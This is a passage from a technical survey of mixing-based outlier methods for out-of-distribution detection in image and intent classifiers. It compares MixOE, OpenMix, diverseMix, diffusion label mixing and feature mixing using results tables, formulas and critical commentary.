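| Butterflies | 67.2 / 11.5 | 69.0 / 6.6 | 69.1 / 2.4 | 61.5 / 5.1 | 59.8 / 6.1 |
| Birds | 77.6 / 31.3 | 78.6 / 2.0 | 80.9 / 1.0 | 73.3 / 13.7 | 73.3 / 8.1 |

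Both versions of MixOE accepted fewer near-OOD images than plain training in every row, by 4 to 13 points. Outlier exposure accepted slightly more, even though it had the same ten epochs of fine-tuning, so extra training alone doesn't explain MixOE's gain. Training on the hardest outliers didn't help with near-OOD images either. (The main results table repeats the car figures for that method in the butterfly rows, but the appendix has the correct ones.)

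On birds, MixOE did worse than outlier exposure at detecting far-OOD images, with an FPR95 of 8% to 14% compared with 2%. In one of the three aircraft splits, the averaging version also had an FPR95 2 points higher than plain training on held-out aircraft, although its AUROC was higher (80.9 compared with 77.6). Each split has only about 330 of these near-OOD images, so chance could explain the difference in FPR95.

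Even with MixOE, the bird classifier accepted 73% of unknown species at the usual threshold, so a system that must reject unfamiliar birds would need another safeguard.

Averaging raised accuracy by a mean of 0.9 points and cut-and-paste by 1.1, while outlier exposure lowered it by 0.3. Zhang and colleagues suggest that blends close to the ID images act as extra training data, which would matter here because many classes have only tens of images.

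The researchers tested MixOE only with MSP, which suits a loss that controls confidence. Its results with MLS, energy or KNN are therefore unknown. On the plain networks, the energy score did worse than MSP on near-OOD images from all four collections, so the choice of score could matter. They also tried the Mahalanobis score, but it produced invalid numbers.

### Mixup and outlier exposure side by side

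A simpler method is to use Mixup on the known images and outlier exposure on the outliers. Zhang and colleagues tried this and found that accuracy could fall by as much as 10%. At the 95% threshold, the share of OOD images rejected could be 10% lower than with the MSP baseline for far-OOD images and 20% lower for near-OOD images.

They blame similar inputs that receive different targets. In their two-dimensional plots, some blends of known images overlapped with the auxiliary outliers. An even cat–dog blend has a target of 50% cat and 50% dog, while an outlier with nearly the same features has a target of 10% for each of ten classes. If the network can't tell the two apart and they are equally common, its loss is lowest when it predicts the average of their targets: 30% cat, 30% dog and 5% for each other class. The network is then underconfident on the blend and overconfident on the outlier.

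MixOE avoids this particular conflict because all its targets follow one rule, in which confidence falls as the outlier's share grows.

The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. The plots show a network's features before the combined training, and that training could have moved the two groups apart. A conflict between training on blends and training on outliers also doesn't directly explain why accuracy on clean photographs fell so far. Zhang and colleagues describe the failure only in words and don't say which datasets or loss weights produced the largest drops.

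Their version of Mixup already included a loss on clean images, as RegMixup does, so adding one does not reliably prevent the failure. Someone with a Mixup recipe and a collection of outliers should either replace the Mixup term with MixOE or switch it off before adding outlier exposure. In both cases, they should check accuracy as well as detection.

### Logit MixOE

MixOE makes its blends from pixels. Shinohara, Fukuda and Aizawa (2025), in *Logit Mixture Outlier Exposure for Fine-grained Out-of-Distribution Detection*, also blend the network's outputs. They run the ID image and the outlier through the network separately and average their logits:

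$$\tilde{z} = \lambda z(x_{\text{in}}) + (1-\lambda)z(x_{\text{out}}).$$

The training loss has three terms:

$$L = \text{CE}\bigl(p(x_{\text{in}}), y_{\text{in}}\bigr) + \eta\,\text{CE}\bigl(\text{softmax}(\tilde{z}), \tilde{y}\bigr) + \lVert \tilde{z} - z(\tilde{x}) \rVert_2.$$

The first term is the ordinary loss on the clean ID image. The second compares the blended logits with MixOE's target ỹ. The third, a consistency term, compares the blended logits with the network's logits for the blended image x̃. Suppose the ID image has logits (6, 0, 0), the outlier has logits (0, 0, 0), and λ is 0.5. The blended logits are then (3, 0, 0). If the network's logits for the blended image are (5, 1, 0), the consistency term is √(2² + 1²) ≈ 2.24. The paper uses different symbols for the λ that blends the images and the λ that blends the logits, but the comparison only makes sense if the two values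 are equal.

The second term also limits how confident the network can be on clean images. Suppose there are ten classes, an outlier's logits are all 0, and an ID image has a top logit of a and nine others at 0. At λ = 0.6, the blended top logit is 0.6a. The target is 0.64 for the true class and 0.04 for each other class, so matching it requires e^{0.6a} = 16, which gives a ≈ 4.6. The confidence on the clean image is then about 92%. The ordinary loss favors higher confidence, but the blended loss counteracts the increase.

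Shinohara and colleagues fine-tuned ResNet-50 networks on birds, aircraft and butterflies, again with WebVision outliers. At α = 1, their results (AUROC / FPR95 / accuracy) were:

| Method | Birds | Aircraft | Butterflies |
|---|---|---|---|
| MixOE | 99.32 / 3.50 / 84.88 | 99.45 / 1.22 / 88.72 | 99.54 / 1.43 / 88.54 |
| MixOE with consistency | 99.82 / 0.37 / 79.63 | 99.94 / 0.52 / 89.24 | 99.43 / 1.56 / 87.63 |
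| Logit MixOE without consistency | 97.57 / 12.75 / 82.75 | 98.47 / 5.90 / 85.76 | 99.20 / 3.52 / 89.06 |
| Logit MixOE with consistency | 99.84 / 0.83 / 81.50 | 99.98 / 0.00 / 89.24 | 99.53 / 1.04 / 87.63 |

Without the consistency term, Logit MixOE had a lower AUROC than MixOE on all three datasets. With the term, it beat MixOE by about half a point on birds and aircraft and tied on butterflies. Adding the term to MixOE gave nearly the same AUROC as Logit MixOE with the term, so most of the gain comes from the consistency term.

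When Shinohara and colleagues added the term to MixOE, accuracy on birds fell by 5.3 points. They observed that the term shrinks the logits and moves OOD logits towards zero, which may erase some of the differences between known classes. The bird networks with the term lost still more accuracy at larger values of α.

These results probably don't measure near-OOD detection, although the researchers say they tested on held-out classes. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, MixOE had an AUROC of only 78 to 81 on held-out bird species, compared with 99.32 here.

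The published accuracies suggest that the ID images came from the validation sets instead of the test sets. Allowing for rounding, every accuracy corresponds to a whole number of correctly classified images out of 800 for birds, 576 for aircraft and 768 for butterflies. Zhang and colleagues' test sets are much larger, with about 8,500, 3,000 and 11,500 ID images in the first split. Their validation sets for that split have 809, 604 and 798 images, and dropping the incomplete final batch at a batch size of 32 leaves 800, 576 and 768. If the OOD images also came from the validation data, they were WebVision photographs like those used in training, and near-perfect detection would be unsurprising. This is an inference from the numbers, and only the researchers' code or a replication could confirm it.

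The paper doesn't name its detection score or compare results across several scores. Until someone repeats the comparison on held-out classes with a stated score, MixOE is the better-supported choice for near-OOD inputs.

### OpenMix and wrong answers on known classes

Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, in *OpenMix*, a 2023 paper, use outliers mainly for failure detection, which means rejecting wrong answers on known classes.

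OpenMix adds a "reject" class to the network and mixes each ID image with an outlier. The outlier's share of the label goes to the reject class. At λ = 0.6, a cat image mixed with an outlier has the target 60% cat and 40% reject. As in MixOE, the loss also includes clean ID images.

At test time, the score is MSP over the known classes only. Zhu and colleagues' formula takes the probabilities from the full softmax, so any probability on the reject class lowers the score. For example, an output of 50% cat, 10% dog and 40% reject scores 0.50. Rescaling the known classes to sum to 1 would remove the effect of the reject probability and raise the score to 0.83. They tested OpenMix only with this score.

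They designed OpenMix after finding that outlier exposure makes wrong answers harder to detect. The following figures are for a WideResNet on CIFAR-10. The first column gives the share of wrong answers accepted at a threshold that accepts 95% of correct ones. The second is the usual FPR95, averaged over six far-OOD sets:

| Training | Wrong answers accepted | OOD images accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 30.2% | 40.8% |
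| Outlier exposure | 38.8% | 3.5% |
| OpenMix | 22.1% | 16.9% |

Zhu and colleagues attribute the conflict to how outlier exposure changes the network's features. It packs the images of each known class closer together relative to the distance between classes. This leaves more room for OOD images outside the clusters, but it also removes the differences between easy and hard images within a class that are needed to recognise likely errors. They also found that outlier exposure lowered confidence on correct answers, bringing it closer to the confidence on wrong ones.

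The choice of target matters as much as the mixing. Zhu and colleagues trained a ResNet110 on CIFAR-10 with mixed-in outliers, but used MixOE's uniform target instead of a reject class. This raised the share of wrong answers accepted to 62%, from 43% with plain training. With unmixed outliers in the reject class, the share was 40%, about the same as with the full OpenMix method, but OpenMix had a better AUROC and higher accuracy. MixOE may therefore be a poor choice for a system that must also catch its own errors, although this experiment did not use Zhang and colleagues' fine-grained datasets.

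The conflict also affects the choice of score. For a WideResNet with standard training on CIFAR-100, MSP separated correct from incorrect predictions with an AUROC of 88.5, compared with 85.6 for MLS and 85.1 for energy.

Which method accepts fewer wrong answers and OOD images in total depends on how common OOD images are. The table allows a rough estimate if we treat the two thresholds as equal and assume that outlier exposure has the plain network's accuracy of 95.91%, compared with 97.16% for OpenMix. Among 10,000 inputs of which 1% are OOD, outlier exposure would accept about 157 wrong answers and 3 or 4 OOD images, while OpenMix would accept about 62 wrong answers and 17 OOD images. Outlier exposure would have the lower total once OOD images make up more than about 7% of the inputs.

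OpenMix's OOD results cover only far-OOD sets such as textures, house numbers and scenes, so they don't show whether it shares MixOE's advantage on closely related classes.

### Choosing the outliers

Hendrycks and colleagues found that the variety of the outliers mattered more than their number. They trained a CIFAR-10 network with outliers from 10, 30 and 50 classes of CIFAR-100, and measured the area under the precision–recall curve, which accounts for how rare OOD images are. The area rose from 78.5% with 10 classes to 85.1% with 30, but only to 85.3% with 50. Cutting 80 Million Tiny Images down to 50,000 images made a negligible difference.

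Artificial outliers worked less well than real ones. A network trained with noisy ID images as outliers, made by adding Gaussian noise, did not learn to detect new kinds of OOD image. Training with images from a generative network raised AUROC on CIFAR-10 from 88.1 to 89.6, and further fine-tuning with real outliers raised it to 97.2. OpenMix depends less on real outliers, since even pure noise improved its detection of wrong answers, though real photographs improved it more.

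Outliers that differ from the ID data in trivial ways can also weaken training. In Hendrycks and colleagues' text experiments, the network could learn to tell the outliers from the ID text by superficial cues, and preprocessing the outliers to resemble the ID text improved detection significantly. Differences in image resolution, borders or compression could have the same effect, so both sets of images should be prepared the same way.

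Overlap between outliers and test images can make a method look better than it is. Hendrycks and colleagues removed the CIFAR images from 80 Million Tiny Images, but other pictures of the same classes may have remained. A CIFAR-10 network might have trained on outliers that show CIFAR-100 classes, which would help explain its gain of 5.4 points on the CIFAR-100 test set. For a CIFAR-100 network, these images would belong to classes it is learning, and their uniform targets would contradict their correct labels.

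The code repository for *Outlier Exposure* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich) offers a cleaner set of 300,000 images. It excludes images of CIFAR classes and of the classes in Places and LSUN, two scene collections often used as OOD test sets. OpenMix uses this set for its CIFAR experiments.

Zhang and colleagues filtered WebVision by category and removed 491,000 images related to aircraft, cars, butterflies or birds, about a fifth of the collection. This left no outliers closely related to the near-OOD test classes. But their networks started from weights trained on ImageNet, which includes birds and cars, so they had already learned features from such images. The ranking is still fair because every method started from the same weights, but a network without ImageNet pretraining might detect fewer held-out classes.

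In a deployed system, outliers that resemble the expected unknowns are an advantage. A bird classifier could train with photographs of birds that belong to none of its known classes. To measure how well this works for species that were not collected, the engineer can keep some outlier species out of training and tuning and test on those.

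## Mixing outliers with each other and making them from training data

Outlier exposure and MixOE work best with a varied collection of outlier images. If the collection covers only a few kinds of object, an engineer can mix the outliers with each other, as the 2024 method diverseMix does. Without a collection, the engineer can mix images from two known classes and train the network to treat the result as unknown, whereas mixup would label the same mixture as part one class and part the other.

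On CIFAR-100, diverseMix halved the share of OOD images accepted, compared with training on the same outliers unmixed. The evidence for making outliers by mixing known classes is weaker because the published methods add other components that may explain much of their gains.

### The theory behind diverseMix

Let X_aux be the region of input space that the auxiliary outliers come from. The theory defines another set of outliers as more diverse if its region contains all of X_aux and extends beyond it. By this definition, photographs of 100 dog breeds are neither more nor less diverse than photographs of 100 vehicles, because neither region contains the other.

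Mixing outliers gives the region

$$X_{\text{mix}} = \{\lambda x_1 + (1-\lambda)x_2 : x_1, x_2 \in X_{\text{aux}},\ 0 \le \lambda \le 1\},$$

which contains X_aux because λ = 1 returns the original image.

The diverseMix paper then derives an upper bound on the detector's error in use. The bound is roughly the sum of the training error, a penalty for the mismatch between the training outliers and real OOD inputs, and terms for the network's flexibility and the number of training examples. More diverse training outliers reduce the mismatch penalty.

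The reasoning is easiest to follow for detectors that make no training errors. Let H_aux be the set of detectors that accept all ID data and reject everything in X_aux, and let H_mix be the set that also reject everything in X_mix. Rejecting the larger region includes rejecting the smaller one, so every detector in H_mix is also in H_aux. Therefore

$$\sup_{h \in H_{\text{mix}}} \text{error}(h) \;\le\; \sup_{h \in H_{\text{aux}}} \text{error}(h).$$

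The developers proved that, with high probability, mixing the original outliers does not raise the upper limit on the error of any detector that training could produce.

This compares two limits, so the actual errors could be in the opposite order. The limits could also be equal, in which case mixing gains nothing.

The theory assumes that any two images of different classes have a middle range of λ in which their mixture belongs to neither class. Pixel averages probably meet this condition, since an even blend of a chair and a lamp is not a normal picture of either. But the mixture could still resemble an ID class, and then the network would learn to reject inputs it should accept. Pixel averages are also double exposures, which deployed cameras rarely produce. The region that mixing adds may therefore contain few of the OOD inputs that matter, so experiments are needed to test whether mixing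 helps.

### How diverseMix chooses the mixing weights

Ordinary Mixup ignores what the network has already learned. diverseMix gives more weight to outliers that the network still finds familiar:

1. Take a batch of ID images and an equally large batch of outliers.
2. Compute the current detection score S of every outlier, then pair the outliers at random.
3. For each pair, turn the two scores into shares that sum to 1, using a temperature T:

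$$\hat s_i = \frac{e^{S(x_i)/T}}{e^{S(x_i)/T} + e^{S(x_j)/T}}, \qquad \hat s_j = 1 - \hat s_i.$$

4. Draw λ from Beta(ŝᵢα, ŝⱼα) and form the mixture λxᵢ + (1−λ)xⱼ.
5. Train on the ID images with cross-entropy, and add a loss that lowers the scores of the mixtures.

The average of λ is ŝᵢ. If two outliers score 8 and 6, the first gets an average weight of 0.88 at T = 1 and 0.73 at T = 2. When the scores are equal, the program draws λ from Beta(α/2, α/2), so an α copied from a Mixup recipe gives weaker blends here.

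In the main version, S is the energy score and the added loss is

$$\max(0,\, m_{\text{in}} - S(x_{\text{in}}))^2 + \max(0,\, S(\tilde x) - m_{\text{out}})^2.$$

The loss penalises ID images that score below m_in and mixed outliers that score above m_out. Both images in a mixture are outliers, so every mixture has the same target and needs no soft class label.

### What diverseMix gained

The developers trained DenseNet networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with small ImageNet images as outliers, and averaged the results over six far-OOD sets. For ImageNet200, the outliers came from the other 800 ImageNet classes. The baselines include POEM, which selects outliers near the boundary between ID and OOD data. The table gives FPR95 / AUROC:

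| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet200, near-OOD | ImageNet200, far-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy score, no outliers | 28.5 / 94.4 | 65.9 / 81.5 | 70.4 / 81.9 | 53.9 / 89.3 |
| Outlier exposure | 9.7 / 98.3 | 19.5 / 94.9 | 59.1 / 86.9 | 55.0 / 90.5 |
| Energy loss with outliers | 4.6 / 98.9 | 19.3 / 96.7 | 60.7 / 86.0 | 58.1 / 89.7 |
| MixOE | 14.5 / 97.2 | 27.7 / 92.9 | 68.4 / 83.4 | 50.5 / 90.6 |
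| POEM | 2.5 / 99.4 | 15.1 / 97.8 | – | – |
| diverseMix | 1.9 / 99.4 | 8.5 / 98.2 | 59.8 / 86.4 | 48.6 / 91.4 |

diverseMix had the lowest FPR95 everywhere except on near-OOD images, where outlier exposure was slightly better. Its accuracy stayed within 0.6 points of plain training on all three datasets.

MixOE did much worse than outlier exposure on near-OOD images here, although it did better on birds and aircraft. This may be because the other 800 ImageNet classes already include classes similar to the test classes, so MixOE has less to add.

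A further experiment separates ordinary mixing of outliers from the adaptive weights:

| Treatment of the outliers | CIFAR-10, FPR95 | CIFAR-100, FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| Unmixed | 5.43 | 16.30 |
| Mixup | 4.00 | 12.56 |
| CutMix | 5.76 | 15.95 |
| diverseMix | 1.92 | 8.51 |

On CIFAR-100, ordinary Mixup of the outliers accounted for nearly half of the 7.8-point improvement, and the adaptive weights accounted for the rest. Adding noise, erasing patches or changing the colours of the outliers made FPR95 worse on both datasets. The developers conclude that the improvement comes from changing what an image shows. But CutMix also combines two classes in one image and made almost no difference, so this explanation doesn't fully account for the result.

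Mixing outliers does not make up for a lack of variety among them. Cutting the number of outlier categories while keeping the number of images fixed made every method clearly worse, though diverseMix still did best. Cutting the number of images while keeping the categories had little effect. Anyone who copies the CIFAR-10 set-up should also remove outliers that show known classes, since ImageNet contains many dogs, cats and trucks.

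The diverseMix method also worked when tested with outlier exposure's loss and with an extra "unknown" class. These results all come from the method's developers and don't show how KNN or another feature-based score would perform on a network trained with it.

### Mixing class labels inside a diffusion model

When no outliers are available, both inputs to the mixture must come from the training data. *Deep Metric Learning-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Synthetic Outlier Exposure* (Wahd, 2024) mixes class labels and uses a diffusion model to generate images from the mixed labels. A diffusion model turns random noise into an image in many small steps, and this one also takes a class label as input.

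1. Train the diffusion model on the ID images with their one-hot labels.
2. Choose two classes and add their labels. For a cat–dog model, (1, 0) + (0, 1) = (1, 1).
3. Generate images from this combined label and fresh noise.
4. Train the classifier on the real images as usual, and train it to have low confidence on the generated ones.

The published examples for airplane and automobile show single objects with features of both, whereas a pixel average would show two transparent objects. Wahd calls the method interpolation, but the midpoint of the two labels is (0.5, 0.5), and the method uses their sum, (1, 1). Some of the strangeness in the images may therefore come from an unusually large label.

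The classifiers use metric learning, which trains the angle between an image's features f(x) and a weight vector w_c for each class. The detection score is the largest cosine similarity:

$$S_{\cos}(x) = \max_c \frac{w_c^{\top} f(x)}{\lVert w_c\rVert\,\lVert f(x)\rVert}.$$

Several of the losses add a margin to make training stricter. ArcFace, for example, replaces cos θ with cos(θ + m) for the correct class. If the angle θ is 40° and the margin m is 29°, the loss uses a similarity of 0.36 instead of 0.77, so training keeps pulling the features closer to their class vector.

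Wahd trained ResNet-50 networks on CIFAR-10. Arrows run from training without the generated images to training with them. The softmax network uses MSP and the others use cosine similarity:

| Loss | AUROC, CIFAR-100 | AUROC, Tiny ImageNet (resized) | AUROC, SVHN | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 91.3 → 91.9 | 95.0 → 97.3 | 95.5 → 96.2 | 96.98 → 96.54 |
| Scaled cosine | 86.9 → 93.4 | 94.5 → 98.4 | 96.6 → 98.5 | 92.28 → 96.78 |
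| AdaCos | 88.5 → 89.4 | 88.0 → 95.3 | 97.8 → 96.4 | 96.39 → 95.80 |
| ArcFace | 87.8 → 90.2 | 85.8 → 96.5 | 96.8 → 97.9 | 96.41 → 95.81 |
| CosFace | 84.4 → 90.2 | 89.5 → 95.2 | 95.1 → 96.9 | 96.08 → 95.61 |
| SphereFace | 87.4 → 88.8 | 88.6 → 93.5 | 96.8 → 97.6 | 96.21 → 95.70 |

The generated images helped in all but one of these comparisons, though they usually lowered accuracy by about half a point. The largest gain on CIFAR-100 is doubtful because the scaled-cosine network started with an accuracy of only 92.28%. That suggests a poor training run, so much of the improvement could come from a better classifier.

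Metric learning contributed less than the paper's title suggests. With the generated images, the ordinary softmax network had a higher AUROC on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet than AdaCos, ArcFace, CosFace and SphereFace. The softmax network's gain on CIFAR-100 was only 0.6 points, and the paper does not report FPR95.

The experiment also doesn't show whether mixing matters, because it lacks a control network trained to reject diffusion images generated from ordinary single-class labels. Such a network might improve too. Wahd notes that an earlier method, CMG, mixed labels in the same way but generated images with a variational autoencoder.

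*Dream the Impossible*, a 2023 paper on generating outliers with a text-guided diffusion model, gives a less favourable result for interpolation. With CIFAR-100 as ID data, interpolating between the embeddings of two class names gave an AUROC of 87.09, compared with 90.15 for the paper's own method, Dream-OOD, which samples embeddings from low-probability regions near the edge of the known classes. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, interpolation gave 90.82 and Dream-OOD gave 92.02.

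*Foundations of Unknown-aware Machine Learning* (2025) reports that interpolated name embeddings tend to produce normal images of known classes instead of hybrids, which may explain the gap. Interpolation still had a higher AUROC on both datasets than generating images from the names of real classes outside the training set.

### Interpolating the features of known classes

Mixing features requires no image generator. It also suits text, because two sentences can't be averaged letter by letter. In *Out-of-Scope Intent Detection with Self-Supervision and Discriminative Training*, Zhan, Liang and colleagues (2021) used it for systems that sort users' requests by intent, such as "report a lost card", and must also recognise requests that match no known intent.

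They encode each request as a vector h with the language model BERT and mix two requests with different intents:

$$\tilde h = \lambda h_i + (1-\lambda)h_j, \qquad y_i \ne y_j.$$

Each mixture is labeled as a new "unknown" class. The mixing weight λ is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and training also uses real sentences from unrelated datasets as easier outliers. At test time, the system rejects a request if "unknown" is the most probable class, so it needs no threshold.

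The researchers hid some of the intents in four datasets during training. The table compares the best of five earlier methods with theirs by macro-F1, which balances missed and false detections within each class and then averages over the classes:

| Share of intents known | CLINC150 | StackOverflow | Banking | M-CID-EN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 67.7 → 80.7 | 60.5 → 65.6 | 58.3 → 69.9 | 50.1 → 79.7 |
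| 50% | 82.9 → 86.7 | 74.2 → 78.6 | 76.5 → 79.2 | 72.4 → 79.7 |
| 75% | 89.0 → 89.4 | 84.8 → 85.9 | 85.7 → 87.0 | 81.0 → 82.8 |

The gains shrink as more intents become known. Accuracy is misleading when only 25% of intents are known. On StackOverflow, about 75% of the test requests then have unknown intents, so rejecting every request would give an accuracy of about 75%, which is higher than the 68.7% that Zhan and colleagues' system reached.

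Zhan and colleagues report that the mixed features helped much more than the real outside sentences. With their choice of λ, one of the two requests has over 90% of the weight in a fifth of the mixtures, yet the label is still entirely "unknown". They regard these hard examples as useful, but such examples could also train the system to reject genuine requests. *Improved Out-of-Scope Intent Classification with Dual Encoding and Threshold-based Re-Classification* (2024) instead draws the weight from a specified range, which gives some control over how hard the outliers are.

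*DROID* (Rashwan, Zawbaa and colleagues, 2025) extends that work and mixes the combined features of two sentence encoders. It reports macro-F1 gains over earlier systems of 6–15% for known intents and 8–20% for unknown ones. These gains are for the whole system, including the second encoder and the real outside questions used in training.

DROID also adds a threshold on the largest softmax probability. Rashwan and colleagues mainly choose it by maximising accuracy on known validation requests. But raising the threshold can only reject more of those requests, so no threshold gives higher accuracy than a threshold of zero. It is safer to choose the value that 95% of known validation requests exceed.

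For images, Jung, Seo and colleagues (2025), in *ARES*, combine feature mixing with three other steps:

1. Blend each ID image with a fractal pattern and keep the image's class label.
2. Mix the features of these blended images with each other.
3. Fit one Gaussian distribution to the mixed features and sample points from it that have very low probability. These are the virtual outliers.
4. Train the network to separate the energy scores of the blended images from those of the virtual outliers.

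Averaged over five far-OOD sets, ARES had an FPR95 of 8.6% on CIFAR-10 and 38.1% on CIFAR-100. VOS, an earlier method that samples outliers from Gaussians fitted to unmixed features, had 32.3% and 71.6%. RONF, which mixes VOS's virtual outliers with each other, reported 22.6% and 45.5%. These ARES results came from 500 epochs of training, far more than most baselines used, but with 100 epochs it still reached 13.5% on CIFAR-10.

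Feature mixing seems to contribute little to this result. With LSUN-C, a set of scene photographs, as the OOD data, FPR95 was 6.00% for the full method and 7.05% without feature mixing. The full method's other results on the same data were 6.12% and 4.80%, so the difference is within the variation between runs. Removing the fractal step raised FPR95 more, to 11.25%.

The arithmetic also suggests a small role. Jung and colleagues call the mixing step "expansion", but averaging two independent feature vectors with covariance Σ gives

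$$\text{Cov}(\tilde h) = \bigl(\lambda^2 + (1-\lambda)^2\bigr)\Sigma.$$

With their setting of α = 2, the factor averages 0.6, so the Gaussian fitted to the mixed features is narrower than one fitted to the unmixed features would be. Sampling points of very low probability has to compensate for the narrower fit.

### When a mixture looks familiar

A mixture may fail as a stand-in for OOD inputs because, by the same formula, its variance at λ = 0.5 is half that of real features. An even mixture therefore tends to lie closer to the centre of the training data than a real image does, and would count as more typical under a score based on distance from that centre.

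Evidence from images is mixed. *Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models* (2019) reports that generative models assigned much lower probability to interpolated images of handwritten digits than to real ones, but on CIFAR-10 they assigned higher probability to the interpolated images. Xiong and colleagues' equal-weight blends got maximum logit scores similar to those of real OOD images. A mixture can lie well inside the training data and still get an uncertain class prediction, so whether it looks like an outlier depends on the score.

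Two 2025 papers try to move pseudo-outliers further from the in-distribution (ID) data. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adaptive Top-K Logits Integration* treats even Mixup blends as part of the ID distribution, so it combines them with an equal number of features sampled outside that distribution, using a single Gaussian fitted to all the training data.

*Extremely Simple Multimodal Outlier Synthesis for Out-of-Distribution Detection and Segmentation* (2025) swaps features between two types of input data instead of averaging them. Suppose two uncorrelated features have the same mean but variances of 1 and 4. If we divide each squared deviation by its feature's normal variance and add the results, the expected total for real data is 1 + 1 = 2. After a swap, the expected total is 4/1 + 1/4 = 4.25, so the example looks less typical. If the variances were equal, swapping would not change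 the expected total.

A mixture can also resemble a third class. If the features of small, medium and large dogs lie along a line, the midpoint between small and large falls on medium. Labelling it "unknown" would teach the network to reject medium dogs. Such overlap is less likely when the class centres are all equally far apart. If three centres form a triangle with sides of length 1, the midpoint of one side is 0.5 from its two parent classes and 0.87 from the third.

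### Checking mixtures against real inputs

An engineer can check for these problems before training on the mixtures. This requires a network trained the standard way, held-out ID images, and some real near-OOD and far-OOD images that are not used in the final test.

1. Make about 1,000 mixtures from held-out ID images, using the planned method and weights. For diverseMix, mix held-out outliers instead.
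2. Count how often the network confidently assigns a mixture to a class that neither parent belongs to. For diverseMix, count confident assignments to any known class. Look at these images, and leave out pairs of classes that often cause the problem.
3. Compute two AUROCs with the score planned for use. One is the probability that an ID image scores higher than a mixture, and the other is the probability that a mixture scores higher than a real OOD image. Do this separately for near-OOD and far-OOD images.

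| ID above mixture | Mixture above OOD | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Near 50% | Well above 50% | Mixtures look familiar, and training on them may cause false rejections |
| Well above 50% | Near 50% | Mixtures score like real OOD inputs and are worth trying |
| Near 100% | Well below 50% | Mixtures look stranger than real OOD inputs and may be too easy |

4. Repeat the comparison with KNN or another feature-based score, since two groups can have the same confidence for different reasons. It also helps to measure whether real OOD images lie closer to the mixtures than to the ID training images.
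5. Train with the mixtures and test on new real OOD images. If the network now rejects nearly all mixtures but detects real OOD inputs no better, it has probably learned to recognise the mixing itself.

A control can confirm that last problem. For pixel mixing, the control is a blend of two images of the same class. For a diffusion model, it is an image generated from a single class label. If the network rejects these controls as well, it is responding to transparency or to traces of the generator instead of unfamiliar content.

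Jung and colleagues made this kind of comparison for CIFAR-10, with SVHN as the real OOD data. The energy scores of VOS's virtual outliers overlapped those of ID images, while the scores of ARES's virtual outliers were closer to those of SVHN images. This supports ARES for far-OOD inputs, but evaluating it for near-OOD inputs would require a comparison with CIFAR-100 images.

If even a narrow set of real outliers is available, diverseMix is the better-supported starting point because its paper reports the effect of mixing separately. Without outliers, a pseudo-outlier method should have to beat plain training with KNN, which needs no generator or retraining.

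| Method | What it mixes | Label or target of the mixture | Data needed | Score tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| diverseMix | Pixels of two outliers | Low energy score | ID images and auxiliary outliers | Energy |
| Diffusion label mixing | One-hot labels of two known classes | Low confidence | ID images, used also to train the generator | Maximum cosine similarity; MSP for the softmax network |
| BERT feature mixing | Features of two known intents | Extra "unknown" class | ID text and unrelated sentences | None; rejects if "unknown" is most probable |
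| DROID | Combined features of two known intents | Extra "unknown" class | ID text and unrelated questions | Maximum softmax probability |
| ARES | ID images with fractals, then their features | Class label for the fractal blends; separate energy scores for the virtual outliers | ID images and fractal patterns | Energy |
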